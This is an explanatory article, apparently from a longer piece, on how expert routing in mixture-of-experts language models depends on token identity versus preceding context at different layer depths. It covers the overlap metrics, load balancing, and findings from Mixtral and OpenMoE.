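# How the context-sensitivity of expert routing changes with layer depth in mixture-of-experts language models

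## How a router chooses experts, and how its use of context is measured

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only part of its network to process each token (a word or word fragment). Most of its layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, called a router, that picks a few experts for each token. Developers can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation per token. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model from Mistral AI, uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024).

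Researchers disagree about what determines a router's choice of experts. A common account is that routers in a model's early layers choose based on the word itself, while those in the middle and later layers choose based on the surrounding text and its meaning. Judging this account requires knowing what information reaches the router at each depth, and what researchers measured when they report that routing "depends on context".

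### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 201,088. A token's identity is its entry in the vocabulary, regardless of the surrounding text, so the colon in "10:30" and the colon after "as follows" have the same identity.

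For each entry in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training. In Mixtral, it has 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the token's hidden state, the vector that represents the token as it passes through the layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so the embedding remains as one term in a growing sum. For this reason, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream.

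A layer makes two such updates. Attention comes first: for each token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a mixture of information from all of them in proportion to the weights. Attention is the only step at which information moves from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward network comes second and treats every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two steps as

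H = X + Attention(LN(X))

Y = H + FFN(LN(H))

where X holds the hidden states that enter the layer, Y those that leave it, and LN is a normalization that rescales each vector.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces only the feed-forward network, which comes after attention. The router's input, H, therefore already includes information from the preceding tokens, even in the first layer. This means the first router can send the same token to different experts in different sentences. Whether it often does so has to be measured, because H also includes the token's embedding, which may outweigh what attention has added.

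In some models, the first router receives more context. The small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer (*Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, 2026), so its first router comes after two rounds of attention. In other cases, the first layer's routing uses no context. If that layer computed attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, both from X, its router would receive only the token's embedding. Hash routing has no learned router and assigns experts by a fixed rule based only on token identity. The first token of a text also has no earlier tokens to provide context.

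Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so "context" here means the preceding text. In "the bank raised its rates", the word "rates" cannot affect which experts the router chooses for "bank". An experimenter testing whether the router separates two senses of a word must therefore put the words that distinguish the senses before that word.

### The expert layer

Let h be a token's hidden state after attention and normalization. The router is a matrix P with one row for each expert, and it computes a list of scores

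g = P h

Each score is the dot product of h with one expert's row. The router then selects the k experts with the highest scores, a rule called top-k selection. The selected experts each process h, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

MoE(h) = Σ s_e · FFN_e(h), summed over the selected experts e

where the weight s_e comes from the scores, usually through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Because the scores are a linear function of h, similar hidden states get similar scores, and much of the argument about routing is really an argument about hidden states.

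Suppose a router with k = 2 gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. It selects experts 1 and 2. Mixtral applies a softmax to these two scores, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the softmax to all four scores before selecting, which would give the same two experts weights of 0.61 and 0.22. Both methods select the same experts because a softmax keeps the order of the scores. Now suppose that a different preceding sentence lowers the second score from 1.0 to 0.4. Expert 3 replaces expert 2. If the score fell only to 0.6, the weights would change but the selection would not. Context can therefore change the hidden state, and even the scores, in ways that a record of the selected experts does not show.

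A router can distinguish inputs more finely when it has more combinations of experts to choose from. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts per layer, which allows 28 combinations, while OLMoE selects 8 of 64, which allows more than 4 billion (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*).

Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. They are meant to handle what is common to all tokens, leaving the routed experts free to specialize. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by training one model that used 4 of 32 routed experts and another that used 3 of 31 plus a shared one. The model with the shared expert did slightly worse, and they suggest this is because it allows only 4,495 combinations of experts, compared with 35,960 for the other. DeepSeek's models still use shared experts. Comparisons of routing have to exclude shared experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite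 has 2 of them and selects 6 of 64 routed ones, so if all were counted, two tokens with no routed expert in common would still appear to share 2 experts out of 8.

The other standard ingredient is load balancing. Left to themselves, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any balancing, the first layer at first sent every token to a single expert; a second one later came into use, and the rest stayed nearly idle. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimizes together with the prediction error:

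L = N · Σ f_i · P_i, summed over all N experts

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i (unrelated to the router matrix) is the share of routing probability that expert i receives. With four experts and k = 1, the loss is 1 when tokens and probability are spread evenly, and 4 when every token goes to one expert with full probability.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method of balancing load across experts. Training lowers an expert's bias after any step in which the expert received too many tokens, and raises it after any step in which it received too few. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting experts, but computes the weights from the original scores. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very small balancing loss within each sequence.

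Both methods influence how often the router uses each expert, without prescribing which tokens each expert receives. A router could balance its load perfectly by dividing either the vocabulary or meanings among the experts.

### Three meanings of context-dependence

Papers on routing use "context-dependent" for at least three findings, and a model can show one of them without the others.

Routing is context-sensitive in the strict sense if the same token gets different experts when the text before it changes. Wang and colleagues test this in gpt-oss-20b by putting the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into code. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) test it by following 500 colons through the layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of these colons introduce a type annotation in Python, some introduce a clause, and some separate hours from minutes.

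Researchers can also test whether different tokens share experts when their contexts or meanings are alike. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) replace one word in a sentence. For example, they change "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" to "splendid" in one version and "notable" in another, then check whether "splendid", the closer synonym, shares more experts with "glorious" than "notable" does. They test one word in two senses in a separate experiment.

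To test whether routing depends on topic, Jiang and colleagues asked whether Mixtral sends scientific papers, philosophy and computer code to different experts. Muennighoff and colleagues define an expert's domain specialization as the share of a domain's tokens for which the expert is among the k selected. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, that share would be 12.5% (8/64) in OLMoE and 25% (2/8) in Mixtral, so only departures from those figures count as specialization.

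A router could pass the synonym test and show differences between topics without using context at all. If it were a lookup table from vocabulary entries to experts, it would always send the same token to the same experts. Yet the table might happen to list "glorious" and "splendid" under one expert, and the router would then pass the synonym test. It would also show differences between topics, because code is full of brackets and biology papers are full of "protein". A router could also be sensitive to context but show no preference for any topic. For example, it might send the colon in a time of day and the colon before a list to different experts in every kind of document.

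A difference between topics is therefore weak evidence that a router uses context, unless the researcher compares tokens that occur in all of the topics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as split between reports of experts with preferred domains and analyses that trace routing to token identity. Part of that split arises because the studies address different questions. Zhou and colleagues do compare shared tokens, but they examine the neurons inside the experts rather than the router's selections. They rank neurons by how much each contributes to the layer's output, and find that two samples from one domain agree on the top neurons far more than samples from different domains do. Most of the gap remains when they look only at token types that occur in all the domains. This is better evidence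 than a plain topic comparison, but it still concerns contributions within experts, which can differ between domains even when the router picks the same experts.

### Counting experts in common

For both the strict question and the question about similar tokens, most studies compare two selections at the same layer. Jaccard similarity divides the number of experts in both selections, o, by the number in at least one. Since each selection has k experts, the similarity is o / (2k − o).

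If a model selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and two tokens have 5 experts in common, the two selections cover 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different experts. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, even though each token shares 5 of its 8 experts, or 62.5%, with the other.

Jaccard similarity takes no account of luck. Each of the k experts in one selection has a chance of k/N of appearing in a random second selection, so random choice gives an average of k · k/N = k²/N experts in common. Olson and colleagues subtract this amount and rescale:

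corrected overlap = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Random choice now scores 0 on average, and identical selections score 1. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two human raters. In the example, k²/N is 64/256 = 0.25, so the corrected overlap is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.61. In OLMoE, 5 experts in common out of 8 would give the same Jaccard similarity of 0.45, but two random selections would share one expert on average, so the corrected overlap falls to 4/7, or 0.57.

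Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts for each token, so two random selections have an average of 4/8 = 0.5 experts in common. If two tokens have 1 expert in common, the corrected overlap is (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.33, which happens to equal the Jaccard similarity. Mixtral results need to be averaged over many pairs of tokens because a single pair provides almost no information. The corrected overlap can only be −0.33, 0.33 or 1, and two random selections have exactly one expert in common 43% of the time. With 8 of 256 experts, two random selections would have 5 or more in common about once in three million tries.

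The correction also assumes that the router uses all experts equally often, which may not hold on a narrow kind of text. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, recorded the routing of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model, while it wrote sorting functions in C. In layer 14, one expert was among the selected 8 for 67% of all tokens, and another was never selected. If expert i is selected for a share p_i of tokens, two unrelated tokens have Σ p_i² experts in common on average. The popular expert alone contributes 0.67² = 0.45 to that sum, more than the 0.25 that the uniform formula gives for all 256 experts together. The difference hardly matters for a pair of tokens with 5 experts in common, but for a pair with fewer than one on average, accounting for it can eliminate the apparent agreement.

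A smaller problem is that both measures count a change in the lowest-ranked selected expert as heavily as a change in the top one, though the lowest-ranked expert may have little weight. Both also pick up noise. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) note in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that near-ties between scores, rounding and GPU behaviour can occasionally flip a selection even when the text is identical.

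Some studies instead compare expert paths, the sequences of experts that tokens visit from layer to layer. Ye and colleagues take the top-scoring expert at each layer and group tokens whose paths match exactly over layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. This standard is strict. If two tokens had a 90% chance of sharing the top expert at each of those nine layers, independently, their whole paths would match only 39% of the time. Matching paths are therefore strong evidence that the model processes two tokens similarly, but paths that don't match may differ at only one layer.

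### How much the token leaves open

Overlap works on pairs. One can also take every occurrence of a token at once and ask how uncertain the router's choice remains for someone who knows the token and nothing else. The unit of uncertainty is entropy, written H, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 2 bits for four. The ratio

H(expert | token) / H(expert)

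is the share of the uncertainty about the expert that is left once one knows the token's identity. A lookup table scores 0. A router whose choices had no relation to token identity would score 1.

In an invented example with k = 1, half of a text's tokens are "bank" and half are "the". The router sends "bank" to expert 1 half of the time and to expert 2 the other half, depending on the sentence. It always sends "the" to expert 3. Overall, the experts receive 25%, 25% and 50% of the tokens, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Once the token is known, the remaining entropy is 1 bit for "bank" and 0 bits for "the", or 0.5 bits on average. Dividing this average by the overall entropy gives a ratio of 0.33. This ratio describes neither token, and it doesn't show whether the routing of "bank" varies with the word's sense, the topic of the text, its position in the sentence or something else.

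*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses a related measure, which it calls a standard proxy for specialization. The measure is zero when routing is uniform and ignores the token, where "token" means the router's whole input, including context. A high value therefore shows that routing is decisive, but not whether it depends on token identity or on context.

Rare tokens bias the ratio downwards. If a token splits evenly between two experts, its true entropy is 1 bit. But if it occurs only once in the sample, its measured entropy is 0, because a single occurrence goes to only one expert. With two occurrences the measured value averages 0.5 bits, and with four it averages 0.78. This bias makes routing look more token-based than it is. Muennighoff and colleagues report a related quantity, the share of a token's occurrences that go to one particular expert. When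 they list examples, they leave out tokens that appear fewer than 10 times.

The bias gets much worse if the outcome is the full selection of k experts. Nuriyev and Kulp use this outcome for gpt-oss-20b, where each layer has 35,960 possible selections. They estimate the entropy from 100 million tokens, without splitting by token identity, and expect little bias at that sample size. If the same sample were split over a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, each entry would have about 500 occurrences on average to cover 35,960 possible selections, and most entries would have far fewer. Counting only the top-scoring expert avoids the worst of this bias. As a further check, a researcher can shuffle the token labels and recompute the ratio. The true value is then 1, so any shortfall is bias.

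### The models

Most of the evidence on routing and depth comes from a few open models, which differ widely in how much overlap they would show by chance.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (k) | Shared experts | Overlap by chance (k/N) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 25% | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 12.5% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
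| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 12.5% | Nuriyev and Kulp |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (first without routing) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% | *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 6.3% | Ye and colleagues (layers) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 (first three without routing) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% | DeepSeek-AI |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% | Hayashi and colleagues |

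DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-A22B as having 128 experts, with 8 used per token and none shared. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same expert layout. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers use linear attention, a variant that reduces computation by condensing the preceding text into a running summary.

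Studies usually number layers from 0, so Mixtral's layers run from 0 to 31. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean roughly the first, second and last third of a model's layers. Layer 14 is therefore a middle layer in Mixtral, an early one in Qwen3-30B-A3B and the second-to-last in OLMoE.

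## Why theory predicts that routing changes with depth

A token's embedding contains no context, but the layers gradually add context to the hidden state. Because the router's scores are linear in the hidden state, the influence of context on them should grow with depth. This argument assumes that the added context changes the hidden state in directions that affect the router's scores, and only some directions do. It also gives little guidance about a model's last layers.

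### From a growing sum to a different expert

At the router in layer ℓ, a token's hidden state before normalization is

h = e + (a_0 + … + a_ℓ) + (m_0 + … + m_(ℓ−1))

where e is the embedding, each a is the output of an attention layer and each m is the output of a feed-forward or expert layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that whatever a layer adds stays in this sum unless a later layer removes it. Depth alone therefore does not erase a token's identity. But the embedding enters the sum only once, as Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) note in *TIDE*, while new context can arrive at every layer.

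Measurements on dense models, which have one feed-forward network per layer instead of a set of experts, suggest that context accumulates. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B at positions from the 1st token to the 1,024th. The entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. In deeper layers it levels off at later positions, so deeper hidden states seem to hold information from longer stretches of text. Later layers may also remove some of the embedding. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) finds that in GPT-2 Medium, the token's part of the hidden state and the context's part point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35.

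Context affects the selection only if it changes the differences between experts' scores. For two experts A and B with router rows p_A and p_B, the difference is

g_A − g_B = (p_A − p_B) · h

Raising all the experts' scores equally does not change which ones the router chooses, so a router with N experts can respond to at most N − 1 independent directions of the hidden state, as Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) show in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. In Mixtral, that is 7 directions out of 4,096. Context in the other 4,089 cannot change that layer's choice, but it may change a later layer's, because each router responds to its own set of directions. Ye and colleagues find that the part of the hidden state the router responds to changes much more from one layer to the next than the rest does.

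A toy model shows how a change in context can leave a token's expert the same at a shallow layer but switch it at a deeper one. Each hidden state has two numbers, the first for the token and the second for the context. "Bank" has the embedding (2, 0) and "fund" has (−2, 0). Preceding text about money raises the second number and text about rivers lowers it, by 0.5 at the shallow layer and by 3 at the deeper one. Both layers use the same router for two experts, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so expert 1's score is the first number and expert 2's score is the second. Each token goes to the expert with the higher score (k = 1).

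| Token and preceding text | Shallow state | Expert | Deeper state | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" after money | (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| "bank" after rivers | (2, −0.5) | 1 | (2, −3) | 1 |
| "fund" after money | (−2, 0.5) | 2 | (−2, 3) | 2 |
| "fund" after rivers | (−2, −0.5) | 2 | (−2, −3) | 1 |

At the shallow layer, "bank" goes to expert 1 and "fund" goes to expert 2 in both texts. At the deeper layer, the embeddings are still present but the context outweighs them, so both words go to expert 2 in the text about money and to expert 1 in the text about rivers.

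If the deeper router instead had the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), context would add the same amount to both scores, and "bank" would go to expert 1 in either text, however large the second number grew. Routing can therefore depend on the token alone even when the hidden state contains a lot of context.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues put the link between hidden states and routing into a formal bound. Their Proposition 1 states that for any two tokens i and j,

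‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P Π‖ · ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. Π is a projection that keeps only the main directions of the hidden states in a sample of text, and I − Π keeps the remainder. The factor ‖P Π‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The proof splits the difference between the two hidden states into these two parts, applies the router to each and uses the triangle inequality. If the main directions account for nearly all the variation, the last term is small, and two tokens with similar hidden states must have similar scores.

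In the toy model, the bound is exact because the scores equal the hidden state. The two states of "bank", and therefore their scores, are 1 apart at the shallow layer and 6 apart at the deeper one.

Wang and colleagues checked the relation on token pairs from 16 sequences of web text, at the middle layer of each of five models. When they plotted score distance against hidden-state distance, the points formed a triangle. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states could have close or distant scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, actual score distances fall far below the limit that the proposition sets, so the plot is more informative than the bound.

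According to the paper's abstract, hidden-state similarity is both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity in expert usage, but the triangle supports only the claim that it is sufficient. In the toy model's deeper layer, "bank" and "fund" after text about rivers are 4 apart and still share expert 1. Shared experts therefore do not prove that the model represents two tokens alike.

Similar scores do not guarantee identical selections either. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the margin, where the margin is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. In the earlier example with k = 2 and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the margin is 0.5, so changes below 0.25 cannot alter the selection. Larger changes may also leave it the same.

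Another test by Wang and colleagues shows that small differences in hidden states can change routing. They removed the minor directions from hidden states at the tenth layer of several models, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, and compared the routing of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text with and without them. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only reorder experts that were selected either way. Still, small additions of context should change the lowest-ranked selected experts well before they change the top one.

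### Load balancing and what all tokens share

Tokens can also grow more alike with depth for reasons unrelated to what a text is about. Wang and colleagues computed the direction that best accounts for a sequence's hidden states at each layer of gpt-oss-20b. The share of the hidden states' total squared length along this direction rises with depth. Tokens also grow more similar with depth in the dense models they examined, except in Gemma 3, which places its normalization differently.

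If routers responded strongly to a direction that all tokens share, every token would tend towards the same experts. Proposition 2 describes how load balancing works against this. It writes each hidden state as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is common to all tokens and the ξ_i differ between tokens and average to zero. It then assumes a simplified loss, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an equal share for each of the N experts. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the ξ_i cancel out in the average and only μ matters. The loss is then approximately

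(1/N²) · ‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖²

where the mean over experts is subtracted from each entry of Pμ. The loss approaches zero only when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, which means that μ no longer affects the selection.

Suppose all the text in a training batch for the toy model is about money. At the deeper layer, "bank" and "fund" both go to expert 2, and expert 1 is unused. The alternative router, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), would balance the load by separating the two words. If half of the text were about rivers, the original router would already balance the load by separating the topics. Load balancing can therefore push a router towards token identity or leave it free to use context, depending on the variety of text used to compute the balancing loss.

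In real training, the loss also includes the prediction error, so Wang and colleagues expect routers to weaken their response to the common direction without eliminating it. Their measurements on gpt-oss-20b fit this expectation. After layer 11, the hidden states within a sequence keep growing more alike, but the router's outputs do not. The router's response to the common direction also follows the same curve as the similarity of its selections.

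In Trinity-Mini-Base, an open model from Arcee AI, hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, and the router does not suppress the common direction. According to Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was trained with the AdamW optimizer and a load-balancing loss, while Trinity used the Muon optimizer and a balancing method without such a loss. A second pair of models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight-16B-A3B, share an architecture but differ in the same two ways, and again only the model with the balancing loss shows the suppression. Architecture is therefore a less likely cause, but these comparisons do not separate the effects of the optimizer and the balancing method. The balancing method could plausibly matter because a separate bias for each expert can offset the advantage that μ gives it without changing the router matrix, but this would not explain why Trinity's hidden states stay diverse.

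Wang and colleagues argue that expert usage depends more on context in deeper layers because different tokens' hidden states become more correlated there. This does not necessarily follow, because the direction that the tokens of one sequence share might be the same in every text rather than reflect the subject of that text. It would then make tokens alike without distinguishing one context from another. Comparing the same token in different texts avoids this problem, and when Wang and colleagues did this for "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, they found less overlap in expert usage in later layers.

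### Which layers write what the router reads

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, find that attention outputs do not dominate routing once the embedding's influence fades, even though only attention moves information between positions. A linear router's scores can be divided among the terms that add up to its input, so each term, such as the embedding or the output of one attention layer, contributes a sub-score to every expert. They measure a term's influence by the variance of its sub-scores across experts. Sub-scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have zero variance and cannot affect the selection, while sub-scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 have a variance of 2 and can.

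They applied this method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using web text cut to its first 32 tokens. The embedding's influence is typically high in the first two expert layers and then falls rapidly. Some of that fall occurs because normalization divides every term by the size of the whole hidden state, which tends to grow with depth. In the toy model, the embedding of "bank" adds 2 to expert 1's score at both layers. Dividing by the root mean square of the state reduces this to 1.37 at the shallow layer and 0.78 at the deeper one. Comparing different terms at the same layer avoids this problem, since normalization divides them all by the same number.

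On that comparison, expert-layer outputs usually influence later routing more than attention outputs do. In OLMoE, the routers in layers 0 to 3 are the exception, and a rerun on mathematical problems gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to expert outputs being larger after normalization and to different experts writing in distinct directions. They suggest that attention mostly recombines information already present and that its effects fade sooner.

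A few experts have unusually lasting effects, so routing in a late layer can depend directly on an early layer's output. In OLMoE, removing the sub-scores of one expert in layer 1 reshuffled the ranking of the top experts in layers 5, 10 and 15, while removing those of other experts in layer 1 had little effect. In Mixtral, one expert in layer 1 has a relatively strong influence on routing in layers 28 to 31.

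These findings complicate the simple account but don't refute it. Attention is still the only way for context to enter a token's hidden state, but expert layers can transform and amplify what attention has brought in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) shows this in small dense models. It estimates how much each token in a text contributes to another token's hidden state before and after the feed-forward network. The network changed the relative contributions even though it processes each position separately, but the surrounding steps partly undid the change. In the toy model, an expert that multiplied the second number by five and added the result to the state would turn (2, 0.5) into (2, 3), so "bank" would switch experts at the next router without any new contribution from attention.

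Expert layers can also carry token identity forward. If an early router chooses experts mainly by token, the experts' outputs will differ from token to token, and later routers may respond to those differences long after the embedding's direct contribution has faded. Li and colleagues count only direct contributions, so their results do not show how much of the expert layers' influence comes from context and how much from the token. Texts of 32 tokens also contain little context for attention to use.

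Attention can still affect routing in deep layers. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) suppressed a single attention head (one of the layer's parallel attention units) in layer 19 of the 24-layer Qwen1.5-MoE. The average routing probability of the top four experts fell by 54%. The router could in principle still have selected the same experts, but the measurement includes indirect effects, which a count of direct contributions leaves out.

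### The last layers and the predictions to test

A model predicts the next token from its final hidden state, and this may change what the last routers respond to. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the dense model Llama 3.1 70B on mathematical word problems. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state is steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and grows again in the last few layers. Skipping layers in the second half for earlier tokens barely affects the predictions for later ones, except for some layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers information from the text, while the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift on questions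 about months. Altering the representation of the starting month has the most effect in early layers, while altering that of the last token has the most effect in roughly the last third.

A router that chose experts based on the predicted next token could look either context-dependent or token-based. It would send "bank" to different experts depending on whether the likely next word was "account" or "of". But some tokens have nearly fixed continuations. "Barack" is often followed by "Obama" (an example from Elhage and colleagues), so the router would send "Barack" to the same experts in most texts. Different texts can also lead to the same prediction. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why unrelated prompts use nearly the same experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, whose answers open with a standard formula.

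Differences between tokens may grow again in the final layers. Jaiswal and colleagues placed pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" in otherwise identical sentences and compared their hidden states in a dense model with a billion parameters. The states were close together in most layers and moved apart only in the last few. Part of that separation may arise because hidden states grow in magnitude, since the comparison used raw distances.

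The theory leads to these expectations for routing:

1. The same token in different texts should share most of its experts in the first layers and fewer in deeper ones. If the overlap stays high throughout, the routers are responding mainly to token identity, however much context the hidden states contain.

2. Different tokens in the same context should share more experts as depth increases. This prediction is less secure than the first, because load balancing can cancel the effect of growing similarity between hidden states. A test also needs tokens from unrelated texts for comparison, to separate the effect of a shared context from that of a direction common to all text.

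3. In the last layers, the overlap for the same token could keep falling, level off or rise again. The outcome depends on how closely the routers follow the predicted next token and how far that prediction depends on the current one, and neither follows from the router's linearity.

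## What routing looks like on ordinary text

The simplest way to test these predictions is to run a model on a large sample of text and record which experts it selects. Much of the early evidence came from studies of this kind, as did the best-known claim that routing does not depend on context. Because the researchers do not control the text, a token's identity, topic, grammatical role and position all vary together, which makes it hard to tell which of these the routing depends on.

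### Neighbouring tokens in Mixtral

In January 2024, Jiang and colleagues examined whether Mixtral's experts specialized in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They counted how often tokens from parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, went to each expert in layers 0, 15 and 31. To their surprise, the counts were nearly the same for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers at all three layers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly, most visibly in layers 0 and 31. They note that hidden states correlate strongly with the input embeddings in the first layer, and in the last layer with the output embeddings, which the model uses to predict the next token.

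Depth made a clearer difference when they compared each token with the one after it. They recorded how often both tokens had the same first choice (the expert with the highest score), and how often the tokens shared at least one of their two experts. The table gives the range over eight kinds of text, with the average in brackets.

| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
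| 0 | 13.6–14.9% (14.1%) | 44.9–49.9% (48.0%) |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% (26.4%) | 61.6–67.0% (63.7%) |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% (22.7%) | 44.5–53.6% (50.9%) |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 46.4% |

In layer 0, neighbouring tokens share experts about as often as chance predicts, while in layer 15 they have the same first choice twice as often as chance predicts. In layer 31, first choices still match nearly twice as often as chance predicts, but the share of neighbours with any expert in common is only slightly above chance, and for the mathematics problems it is below chance. If first choices in layer 31 matched 22.7% of the time and everything else were random, 52.7% of neighbours would have an expert in common. The observed share is no higher, so the second choices add no agreement of their own. The same calculation for layer 15 gives 54.9%, well below the observed 63.7%, so the agreement there extends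 beyond the first choice.

Repeated expert choices across neighbouring tokens suggest that routing depends on context, because these tokens usually differ in identity but have almost the same preceding text. In "the bank raised its rates", the token "rates" can attend to everything that "its" can. A router that depends on context should often send both to the same experts. This effect should be weak in the first layer, where attention has acted only once. The percentages fit these expectations.

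A router that ignored context could also produce repetition. Suppose a lookup table sent tokens typical of code to four experts and tokens typical of prose to the other four. Neighbouring tokens in a code file would then have the same first-choice expert 25% of the time, close to the figure for layer 15. Mixtral's even counts across domains are evidence against this particular table, which would send code and prose to different experts, but they don't rule out finer groupings. Pieces of one word, digits of one number and levels of indentation all come in runs, so a table that grouped such tokens would repeat its choices without any information from attention.

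Jiang and colleagues saw some of these runs when they coloured text samples by each token's first-choice expert. The tokens that make up "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did those that make up "Question" in English. Indentation tokens always went to the same expert, particularly in the first and last layers. The team concluded that routing follows syntax more than subject matter, but the samples do not distinguish syntax from token identity, because consecutive indentation tokens are often identical.

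OLMoE shows a similar rise and fall. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, measured how many consecutive tokens are routed to the same expert. These runs are longer than random selection would produce, lengthen mildly with depth, and are longest in the middle layers. Finding the peak in a second model makes it less likely that Mixtral's peak is an accident of its training, but the runs in OLMoE have the same possible causes as those in Mixtral.

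### Fixed experts for each token in OpenMoE

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim against context influencing routing. They trained a family of open models and analysed the routing of one with 8 billion parameters. Only four of its 24 layers, one in every six, contain experts. In each of these four, the router selects 2 of 32 experts for each token, and a fixed feed-forward network also processes every token.

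Xue and colleagues looked for specialization at several levels. Most experts received similar shares of tokens from web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and routing was also similar across four programming languages. Routing differed more between human languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese tokens went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens to expert 14. The pattern was clearest for single tokens. The token "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went mostly to a few experts. The researchers called this context-independent specialization.

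The same pattern helped explain the small differences between domains. In a list of the ten most frequent tokens for each expert, "can", "will" and "would" appeared together under expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" under expert 30. Expert 21, which processed a larger share of the tokens in code and mathematics than in other text, often received the equals sign and the line break. It may therefore appear to specialize in those subjects because it receives tokens that are common in them.

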